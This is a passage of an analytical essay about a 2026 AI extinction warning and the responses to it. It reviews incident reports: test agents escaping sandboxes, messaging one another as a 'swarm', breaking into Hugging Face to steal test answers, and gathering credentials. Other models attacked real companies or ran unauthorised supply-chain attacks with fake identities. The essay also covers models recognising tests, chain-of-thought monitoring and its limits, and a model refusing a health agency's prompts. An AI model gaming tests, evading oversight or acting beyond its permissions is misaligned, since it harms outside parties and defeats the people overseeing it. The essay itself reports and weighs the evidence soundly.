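His former colleagues have a weaker answer because they still hold shares. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would really do it once the share sale brought in billions. Still, what Hubinger wrote would make a strange advertisement. His description of AI's power may make Anthropic's product look impressive, but he also wrote that the company has no plan for controlling what it is trying to build, which probably did not please investors.

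The charge about regulation fits the companies' lobbying better than it fits Coxon, who wanted to restrain the companies that the rules would supposedly protect. A warning can be both profitable and true, so evidence of a motive is a good reason to check the claim against other sources rather than dismiss it.

Wilkins makes a different complaint about Christiano, that his seat on OpenAI's board undermines his warnings. Christiano had already said he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". Someone could think his joining is unlikely to help and still believe that he is afraid.

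The computer scientist Cal Newport accepted that the fear was sincere, which made him angrier. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he wrote that Anthropic's staff were in effect announcing that they were building a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping. He guessed that a quasi-religious belief in salvation through technology drove them.

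Newport thinks "AI" is far too broad a name for the danger. His concern is with agents, ordinary programs that prompt a language model for the next step, carry it out and repeat. Millions of programmers use them safely. He worries about agents that have hacking tools and a model stripped of its safeguards, and that run for days unsupervised with few checks on their actions. He argues that the companies could stop building these immediately and lose almost no revenue. He thinks the abilities of language models are too uneven for such agents to become superintelligent on their own, but he still expects them to do serious harm.

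Newport's narrower description is useful because a regulator can write a rule about hacking tools and unsupervised running time more easily than one about "AI". The claim about revenue is doubtful, since customers will pay for agents that work for days without help. OpenAI's 88-hour run on the Navier–Stokes problem shows why a company would want them. Uneven ability is also less reassuring than he suggests. A system that was superhuman at hacking and AI research could be very dangerous even if it remained poor at much else.

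Hamiel (2026) was blunter in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calling the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and blaming the atmosphere inside the companies for Coxon's belief in it. The insult is partly reasonable, because people who work together, read the same essays and hire one another do not form their opinions independently. Agreement among ten of them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers. But they have also seen models that the public has not, and outside critics' independence does not make up for lacking that access.

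### Why the posts spread

Coxon's announcement drew 150 million views, far more than earlier resignations with much the same message. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million.

paddo credits the replies. Earlier leavers had met with silence from their employers' senior staff, whereas Hubinger and others confirmed Coxon's account within hours. Hubinger's post alone had 40 million views by the time Zeteo copied it. There was some planning as well. paddo writes that The Wall Street Journal published an article quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared, which suggests that he had briefed the paper in advance. People with something to announce often do that, whether or not it is true.

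Lichtenberg gives a political explanation, that a public already annoyed with AI companies was readier to believe the worst of them. Americans had turned against data centres early in 2026, and in a recent Reuters/Ipsos poll 77% of respondents were worried about rising electricity prices. He also cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible each time people hear it, so that more of them repeat it. Nobody can tell from a single thread how much each of these causes contributed.

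The number of views a warning gets is not evidence of whether it is true, because a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Coxon's warning got about 25 times as many views as Leike's, although Leike had led OpenAI's work on AI safety and Coxon was a pretraining researcher four months into his job.

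## What the record of AI systems shows

Several steps of Coxon's argument concern how AI systems behave rather than what their builders fear, and by December 2026 companies and outside testers had published evidence on most of them. The evidence supports him well on the models' capabilities and rate of improvement, but much less on whether people would permanently lose control. None of it bears directly on extinction.

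### Models that broke out of their tests

OpenAI made the larger of the summer's two disclosures. It had been testing how well several models, some of them unreleased, could break into software. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep a model's actions from reaching the outside world. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got onto the internet. In the second week of July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

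Many copies of the models did this together. Agents working on separate tasks had found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software service, which they used to trade discoveries and divide up the work. They sometimes called themselves a "swarm". The test had 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. So the trouble came mostly from agents stuck on problems that may have had no solution. Most of them already had the right answer by cheating, but some had read online that the test also checked how they got it, so they kept attacking. OpenAI's own version of the test did not check this, and the break-in gained the agents nothing.

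The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also took full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the staff who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp its significance. The alert that exposed the affair came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

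OpenAI then stopped the tests and quarantined the model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that this pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Whenever its more capable models can use tools during training and testing, OpenAI now monitors their chain of thought, which Fortune (2026) describes as a kind of "thinking aloud" in text. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight, and they may do worse on an attack that looks different.

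OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security company that supplied the test environments, and they attacked the organisations as though these were part of the exercise. In the most serious case, the models reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, before the host site's security removed it.

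Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the day it began the review, and promised better monitoring and closer checks on its suppliers. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The open internet connection was a human mistake, but what the models did with it is harder to excuse.

The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, doesn't measure how often models misbehave once they have reached a real target. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models involved, attacked a real company in four runs. It eventually recognised in all four that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic found this pattern hopeful but warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents.

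A purpose-built test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that examines frontier models, points the other way. In September, AISI published simulations of whether models would carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people install. (These attacks are unrelated to the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designation.) OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of the simulations, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). It created fake identities in the process, and AISI found that it behaved like this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

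The 29.2% depends on the situations AISI chose, so it doesn't measure how often the model would do this in an ordinary office. But it is a good reason not to assume that alignment improves by itself as models become more capable.

During one of AISI's own routine cybersecurity tests, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". OpenAI also disclosed that, during outside testing, its GPT-5.6 Sol model had taken actions on the public internet that AISI considered unsanctioned. Within a few months, two leading companies and a government institute that specialises in such tests all had models act outside the limits they intended, so carelessness at one company can't account for these incidents.

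### Models that recognise a test

Coxon called it a "daily fact" that models know when someone is testing them, and told Axios that they "will think about the fact that they're being tested". The incident reports support the second statement, because both companies could read what their models wrote while working. OpenAI's agents looked up how the test worked and planned around what they took to be its scoring rules, a behavior OpenAI calls "metagaming".

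Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious software, considered whether its surroundings were real and noted that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026, which it took as proof that somebody had staged its surroundings.

In April, AISI described an experiment in which it put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and took precautions to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

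Models do reason about whether they are being tested, but they can be badly wrong. Coxon worries about a model that recognizes a test and behaves well until it ends. Anthropic's models instead mistook real companies for parts of a test and did real damage that they treated as harmless. Training a model to be relaxed about tests, so that it stops putting on good behavior for evaluators, could make this mistake more likely.

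Test awareness makes safety testing less reliable the more often a model recognises tests and the better it behaves when it does. Suppose a model does something harmful in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see harm in 1% of them, a fifth of the true rate. If it recognises 99%, they will see harm in 0.05%, a hundredth of the true rate.

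These numbers are invented, and the incident reports don't include real ones. Counting the transcripts in which a model mentions a test would not be enough, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Coxon's "daily fact" is believable as a description of his working life, but it doesn't establish whether safety tests make models look slightly safer than they are or are nearly worthless.

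### How well they can hack

The evidence is most impressive on hacking. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company network whose security design had passed a review, and nobody had deliberately left a way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had breached the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time.

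The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cybersecurity safeguards, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not apply where those safeguards are on, as they are for the public. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Nobody was defending the network. A real company may have staff who notice an intruder, lock accounts and disconnect machines, and a model tested without such defenders may do much worse against them.

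The missing safeguards matter less to Coxon's argument than to an ordinary user's safety. OpenAI's models were also running with reduced safeguards when they attacked Hugging Face, because developers remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. A new model therefore has the fewest restrictions when its developers know the least about it. Criminals could also get around the safeguards and use the same abilities deliberately, which worries Michael too.

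Irregular, the company behind the test environments in Anthropic's incidents, tried the models on real software and hardware instead of a simulated network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. The bottom row is the best available check on Coxon's phrase "hack anything", and it shows that some challenges were beyond GPT-6 Astra. The rest of the table supports his warning about speed, since success at least doubled from one model to the next at every level where either model succeeded.

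Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in its safety rules. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help. That falls short of "anything", but it would be enough for the weaker version of Coxon's claim, that a system can break into most of the computers that matter.

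### How much AI research they can do

Coxon's timetable depends most on self-improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before he resigned, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

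The system also needed at least one human intervention in more than half of its successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune describes these as tasks that took the agents four to eight hours, whereas Help Net Security says they would take a person that long. The second description fits OpenAI's other measurements better.

According to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, the company's agents in October completed unaided an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that this average hides large differences between kinds of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

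OpenAI chose the tasks, ran the agents and judged the results, and it has an interest in appearing to be ahead. But it also warned that research has many bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably not keep up with these measures. For example, if a project takes a person 100 hours and agents do 46 of those hours' work instantly, the other 54 hours remain, and the project finishes not quite twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, the agents would have to do 90 hours' worth of the work, including whichever parts they are worst at.

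Invention may be one of those parts. The research intern works on tasks a person has already defined, so its success is weak evidence of whether agents could think of a better training method themselves. An agent could become excellent at such tasks while people still had to supply the ideas. Progress would then speed up, but it would not become self-reinforcing in the way Coxon fears.

In November, the evaluation group METR published less reassuring findings. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research were growing quickly and getting harder to measure. This is a problem for any plan to let the models improve until someone sees the loop begin.

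### From these results to extinction

None of the summer's incidents was a lasting loss of control. OpenAI's agents operated outside its control for days, but once the company understood the situation, it could stop the runs and restrict access to the model. People would lose control permanently only if a system kept running somewhere they could not reach, or made itself so useful or threatening that they dared not shut it down. Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape, and OpenAI's account does not describe any model copying itself elsewhere.

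The system would also need a reason to resist. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. OpenAI's findings are more troubling. Some of its agents drifted from their assigned tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, which is a small, real example of what Coxon meant by systems that "acquire real power and resources". Other agents refused to take part, and one wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Nobody knows which tendency will be stronger in much more capable models, and that probably depends on how developers train them.

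For an AI system to cause extinction, human survival would also have to obstruct its aims, and it would have to win the resulting conflict. The incidents provide almost no evidence that either condition would be met. For example, an agent that steals test answers gains nothing by killing the people who set the test. The lack of observations doesn't refute the theoretical arguments for both conditions, since nobody could observe extinction in advance. But with so little evidence, a reader who accepts every measurement above can still reasonably put the risk of extinction at 10% or at a small fraction of 1%.

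The date is even less certain. AISI tracks the longest hacking tasks that the best models can complete with 80% reliability, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If a model can manage one-hour tasks in December 2026 and the trend continues to the end of 2030, models would then manage tasks of 64 hours (about a week and a half of full-time work) at the slower rate, or almost 1,200 hours (30 weeks) at the faster rate.

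AISI changed its estimate by that much in three months and has since reported that newer models exceeded its earlier trends. The faster forecast may therefore be too slow, or the trend may flatten as tasks get longer. Even a perfect forecast would not show whether Coxon's date is right, because nobody has worked out what length of task a model must be able to complete before people can no longer stop it.

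## What Michael said and how his argument works

In the remarks that reporters quoted, Michael replied to Coxon in two sentences and discussed none of this evidence. According to the Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, he told the conference, "It's easy to get caught up in this sort of doom loop". He then imitated the people caught up in it, saying, "We're going to unemploy 40% of Americans, we're going to destroy humanity". All this, he said, "just goes to fear of data centers, fear of change", and he ended with "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet".

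Economists use "doom loop" for two problems that make each other worse. For example, a government's debts may weaken the banks that hold them, and rescuing the banks then adds to the debts. Michael seems to have used the term more loosely, for a train of thought in which one frightening idea leads to a worse one.

McBride, the Bloomberg reporter, paraphrases the rest of Michael's remarks, including his claim that the free market, industry collaboration and engagement with the government could mitigate the harms. McBride also writes that the remarks touched on fears of a "dystopian" world dominated by unstoppable AI systems, but quotes only the word "dystopian". Michael may have talked about loss of control himself, or McBride may have added the description to explain the word.

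The Next Web shortened Michael's remarks, which made them sound more dismissive. It quoted his comments on data centres and the fear of change but left out his sentence about jobs and humanity. It also listed his remedies as the free market and talking to industry, omitting the government.

### Where the 40% came from

Michael gave no source for the claim that AI would put 40% of Americans out of work, and McBride doesn't supply one. It did not come from the post Michael was dismissing, since Coxon never mentions jobs, unemployment or data centres in his thread. The closest he gets is "revolutionize any field overnight", which describes what AI could do but not how it would affect employment.

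By 40% of Americans, Michael presumably meant 40% of workers, which is about 64 million people. He can't have meant it literally, because 40% of the country's roughly 340 million people is 136 million, or 85% of the roughly 160 million who have jobs.

That is still well above the best-known forecast from inside the industry. In May 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He expected unemployment of 10% to 20% within one to five years, according to the Miami Herald. That October, Senator Bernie Sanders warned in a report that the US could lose nearly 100 million jobs, about 60% of the total. He based the report partly on estimates from ChatGPT, Fortune noted.

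The 40% figure in the Miami Herald's list comes from the consulting firm Mercer, which surveyed 12,000 people around the world and found that 40% of employees feared losing their jobs to AI, up from 28% in 2024. The International Monetary Fund also estimated in early 2024 that AI would affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide, including jobs it might improve as well as jobs it might replace. Michael may have remembered one of these figures as a forecast of unemployment, or he may just have picked a large round number.

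Forecasts published after he spoke were lower too. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reported that Anthropic's scenarios for the American job market included losses of up to one in five white-collar jobs in four years. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in October that Goldman Sachs expected AI to displace one worker in 11. Michael therefore attributed to people worried about AI a higher number than most of them use, which makes their worry easier to dismiss.

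### Explaining a fear

Michael's "doom loop" explains why people are afraid, but it doesn't show that their fear is mistaken. If people would be afraid whether or not the danger was real, their fear is little evidence either way. The danger could still be real, so someone has to check for it directly.

The explanation has some force. If people would fear AI whether or not it was dangerous, their fear is not evidence of danger. But the explanation doesn't weaken the reports on the summer's break-ins or the AI Security Institute's test results, because they record what the models did.

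Michael's remark describes the public mood fairly accurately. Gonzalez (2026) writes in *Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement* that voters around the world have turned against AI because of existential risk as well as job losses and energy use. Brian Merchant, a critic of the technology industry, wrote in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026) that AI will not exterminate the human race, but that the idea that it could may help fuel the movement against big tech. He seems to see the mixing of fears that Michael complained about as an opportunity.

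It describes Coxon poorly. He spent three years making AI models more capable, a job that someone who feared change would be unlikely to choose, and those models could not have existed without data centres.

Michael may have been thinking of AI developers in general, though. The people he imitated say "we're going to" unemploy Americans and destroy humanity, which only the people building the technology could say. On this reading, his point is that developers talk one another into despair, which is close to Hamiel's complaint about the atmosphere inside the companies. That is a serious possibility, but it doesn't fit the second sentence, because the companies don't fear data centres and want many more of them. Michael seems to have treated two groups as one: a public that dislikes what AI is doing to its electricity bills, and a small number of specialists who fear what they are building.

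### Putting unlike worries together

He also grouped together several worries that have little in common. A data centre's electricity use is a local problem that a utility company can measure today. Mass unemployment and extinction are forecasts, the first about the economy and the second about machines that nobody has built yet.

Worries about jobs and about extinction depend on opposite assumptions. A firm will replace its accountants with AI only if the AI reliably does what the firm wants, whereas people lose control of AI when it stops doing what they want. Both could happen, perhaps with different systems or in different years, but evidence about one is little help in judging the other. For example, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he and his colleagues saw no significant impact of AI on the American labour market. That is reassuring about jobs,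 but it doesn't make a model any less likely to break out of its test environment.

Grouping the worries can make the strongest one seem as weak as the others. A listener who thinks that 40% unemployment is absurd and that data centres are harmless may also dismiss the worry about the destruction of humanity, without considering any of the reasons for it.

A better argument for treating the jobs forecast and the extinction forecast together is that some of the same people made both. If AI executives were wrong about jobs, we should trust their other predictions less. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, contrasted McCrory's finding with Amodei's forecast from the year before. Amodei's five years run until 2030, so his forecast has not failed yet, but the slow start is a modest reason to doubt the industry's timetables, including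 Coxon's "end of the decade". It is only a modest reason because Coxon made no forecast about jobs, and because forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. The AI Security Institute, for example, had to raise its estimate of how fast hacking ability was growing.

### The case that people can manage the harms

Michael's claim about mitigation is different because it answers Coxon directly. If markets, companies and governments can deal with the dangers, the warning is at least exaggerated. McBride reports no argument for the claim, so testing it fairly requires supplying the best argument available.

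The argument might start with earlier warnings of disaster. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did come, but they killed far fewer people than that, partly because farmers learned to grow much more food. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it, then released it that November, and no disaster followed. People adapt to new dangers, and those who predict disaster tend to leave that out. The probabilities of extinction that researchers quote are guesses, so a government should hesitate to give up known benefits because of them.

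Delay also carries military risks, which a Pentagon official's job includes weighing. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, China's armed forces may get the better AI first. Michael has stressed the need to modernise against current threats, especially a rising China, according to DefenseScoop's *Department of War's Emil Michael on the tech shift*. Two weeks after his remarks on Coxon, the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

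Finally, an elected government can step in when a danger becomes concrete. In June, Kelley (2026) reported in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* that more than 30 professionals had signed a letter asking the administration to free the model, which suggests that it already had some means of holding a model back. Coxon wrote that a private company should not be the one to launch this gamble. Anyone who agrees should want the public's representatives, for whom Michael works, to decide.

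Michael's case is reasonable, but some parts are stronger than others. The failed prophecies are a good reason to be sceptical of any new one. But some disasters were avoided because people took the warnings seriously. Programmers spent years correcting the date fault known as the millennium bug, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. No one would be alive to confirm a correct forecast of human extinction, so the failure of all past forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems. An unreliable estimate of 10% could be too low as well as too high. Michael offered no better estimate, and it is unclear from the word "mitigated" how much risk would remain.

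The military argument is strong against pacing agreements between American companies, which could fairly be called "unilateral" because they would not bind anybody in China. Coxon also wrote that preventing a global race might take a sacrifice as great as a temporary ban. The argument is weaker against that idea, because an agreement that also covered China would not be unilateral.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year's pause by American companies would lower the chance of losing control of AI from 5% to 4% but raise the chance of China gaining a decisive military lead from 10% to 20%. The pause would be worthwhile only if losing control were more than ten times as bad as Chinese dominance. Someone who thinks that losing control means extinction may well believe that it is. Michael could reply that a year's pause would not reduce the danger by even one percentage point, because nobody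 knows what researchers would do with the extra time. The two sides need to debate how much a pause would change each risk and how bad each outcome would be, and the phrases "doom loop" and "gambling with our lives" do little to address those questions.

Government action can come too late, because officials can respond to a danger only once they know about it. OpenAI took eight days to discover that its own agents were running code on another company's servers, and an outside official would presumably have taken longer. A slow response is good enough for repairable harms, such as a stolen database, but useless against irreversible ones. The administration may also prefer not to use its powers. When the White House announced an executive order and an industry accord on 29 September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them,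 according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

Michael and Coxon are closer on remedies than their language suggests. Coxon also wants AI companies to cooperate, and his temporary ban would need governments. They disagree about the market, which Michael lists as a remedy and Coxon regards as part of the cause. A company whose model deletes its customers' files loses customers to competitors. But in Coxon's account, a company that slows down to be careful also loses ground to competitors, and the market can't correct a company's mistake after a disaster that kills its customers.

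### What he left unanswered

Michael did not respond to the thread's central claim, that AI developers themselves believe their work could kill everyone. By then Hubinger, Marks and Christiano had all backed it or given warnings of their own, as Constantin (2026) noted that evening in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*.

Michael's phrase "one well-written tweet" treats the warning as a piece of good prose. He could have replied that the belief is rarer than Coxon says, that it is sincere but mistaken, or that it is a sales pitch, which would have suited his quarrel with Anthropic, but he would have needed some evidence for any of these. Bloomberg quoted only two sentences from a longer interview, however, so he may have said more on stage.

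The omission looked worse within days, when Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted by paddo). Amodei may be wrong about the danger, but he runs one of the world's largest AI companies, so fear of change does not explain his view.

In the quoted remarks, Michael also did not mention the attack on Hugging Face, which Coxon had cited. It was the obvious topic for a defence audience, because software had attacked a company without anyone ordering it to.

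Few people seem to have replied to Michael directly. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Bloomberg asked about his remarks. The Next Web treated the "doom loop" line as rhetoric and focused more on how much classified work the Pentagon had taken away from Anthropic. The most relevant answer comes from *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk that was not about Michael. In it, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, discussed how the military should prepare for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work). He argued that "only a fool" would dismiss with certainty a warning from people who are frightened of the technology they are building. Michael could meet this modest standard by admitting that there is some chance they are right, and nothing in his quoted remarks rules that out.

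Others who doubt that AI will cause extinction did not share Michael's calm. Merchant thinks what the big technology companies are already doing is bad enough. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complained that the tech world was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real scare between two nuclear powers. This is awkward for Michael because Biddle agrees with him about Coxon but sees the danger in military AI, which is Michael's own area of responsibility.

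### The risks he had taken seriously

Michael had sounded more worried three months before the conference. At a Washington Post event on 4 June 2026, he said he was concerned about the "cyber weapons" that AI companies were releasing, such as Anthropic's Mythos. He said the companies had a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful about what they're doing". Stassis (2026) reported the remarks in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*.

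Two days before Michael's remarks, President Trump had signed an order creating a clearinghouse through which AI companies could volunteer to have the Pentagon check their systems for software vulnerabilities before release. As a remedy, Michael said that a company whose model could serve as a weapon might give the government 30 days to examine it, during which officials could look for weaknesses in places such as electricity grids and public hospitals. He believed that all the companies had agreed to this, and credited OpenAI, Google and "even Anthropic".

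So he did not think AI was harmless or that companies should release whatever they liked. He was also enthusiastic about using AI, and said at the same event that the number of federal employees using it each month had risen from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months.

His other statements from before September concern different risks. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that in March he described the moment when defence leaders realised how much they depended on Anthropic and that they might lose access to its model. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that he also said the military is working out how much autonomy to allow its weapons depending on the risk. It adds that he came to see Anthropic's ethical limits as an irrational obstacle. He evidently accepts that an autonomous weapon can be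 dangerous, but he wants the Pentagon, not the supplier, to set the limits.

In nearly all of these cases the danger comes from people. A hacker or a foreign power misuses a model, or a supplier withdraws one. Even his rules for autonomous weapons depend on commanders being able to decide how much freedom a machine gets. Michael most likely ranks misuse, foreign adversaries and unreliable suppliers well above loss of control. He doesn't deny that AI is risky. In October he threatened AI companies with export controls if they did not cooperate with the government, The Information reported. It isn't clear from his public statements whether he puts the chance of losing control at zero or thinks it too remote to plan for.

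The two kinds of danger are harder to separate than Michael's ranking implies, because a model that can break into a hospital's network for a criminal can also do it on its own. The models that attacked Hugging Face used the same abilities that worried Michael in June, and no adversary was involved. His ranking is still understandable, because criminals and hostile states already exist and will use any tool that works.

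His remedy, a 30-day examination before release, would also have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own tests, before the model was ready to publish. The examination would still give officials time to repair hospitals and power grids before criminals could get hold of a model.

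## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

When Michael dismissed Coxon's warning, he was already in a separate dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use its models. Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision. The Pentagon insisted on using them for "all lawful purposes", with no limits set by the vendor. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon punished it, and two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether that was legal.

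### How the talks failed

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out those two uses, and for a long time the Pentagon did not seem to mind. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Officials cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

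That autumn the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped most but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to other companies as well as Anthropic. Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft wording from early December until 4 March.

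Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated it as essential. I think they are easier to reconcile than she allows. A military that depends on a supplier it considers unreliable might want either to force the supplier to cooperate or to stop using it. But the designation is meant to address sabotage, not dependence on an unreliable supplier.

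Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and barred everyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban would have prevented a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. The government later conceded in court that no law allowed Hegseth to impose a ban that broad.

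Michael then wrote a four-page memo justifying the designation, dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the designation the same day.

### Anthropic's case

Amodei objected to "all lawful uses" because, as The Next Web put it, American law permits domestic surveillance. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". For example, American agencies have bought location records from phone apps without a warrant. Analysts have time to study only a few people's records, but a model could go through everyone's and work out where each person worships and whom they meet. This used to take too much labour to be practical, so no law against it was needed.

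Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough yet to use in them safely, given the consequences of a mistake. He told Michael in January that the company's proposals came from knowing its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That offer is Anthropic's best answer to the charge that it wanted a veto, because the Pentagon could get around a refusal by switching suppliers.

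### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do and an elected president commands it, while Amodei answers to neither voters nor soldiers. An aircraft manufacturer does not choose which wars its planes fly in, and it is hard to see why a software company should.

The limits could also be unclear in an emergency. Some missile defences have to fire faster than a person can decide, and intelligence agencies that monitor foreigners also pick up Americans' calls. Reasonable people could disagree about whether either falls under Anthropic's terms. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception. A commander under attack would not have time to do that.

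Unlike an aircraft, Claude can refuse a request. In 2025 it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The Pentagon feared that Claude might do the same in combat. The Pentagon also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

The details are less damaging to Anthropic than the summary. The health agency was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, not the one it trains for national security customers, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. The "real time" calls were for exceptions to the ban, so Anthropic was offering some flexibility, though not in a form a commander could rely on.

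The two sides disagree most deeply about who should decide what is acceptable when the law is out of date or doesn't address an issue. The Pentagon's lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and much of what they approve never reaches a court. Anthropic's terms would have added an outside check, but an unelected company would have run it. Congress is the obvious body to settle this, since it could write rules for AI surveillance and autonomous weapons that bind both sides.

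### Two laws and two courts

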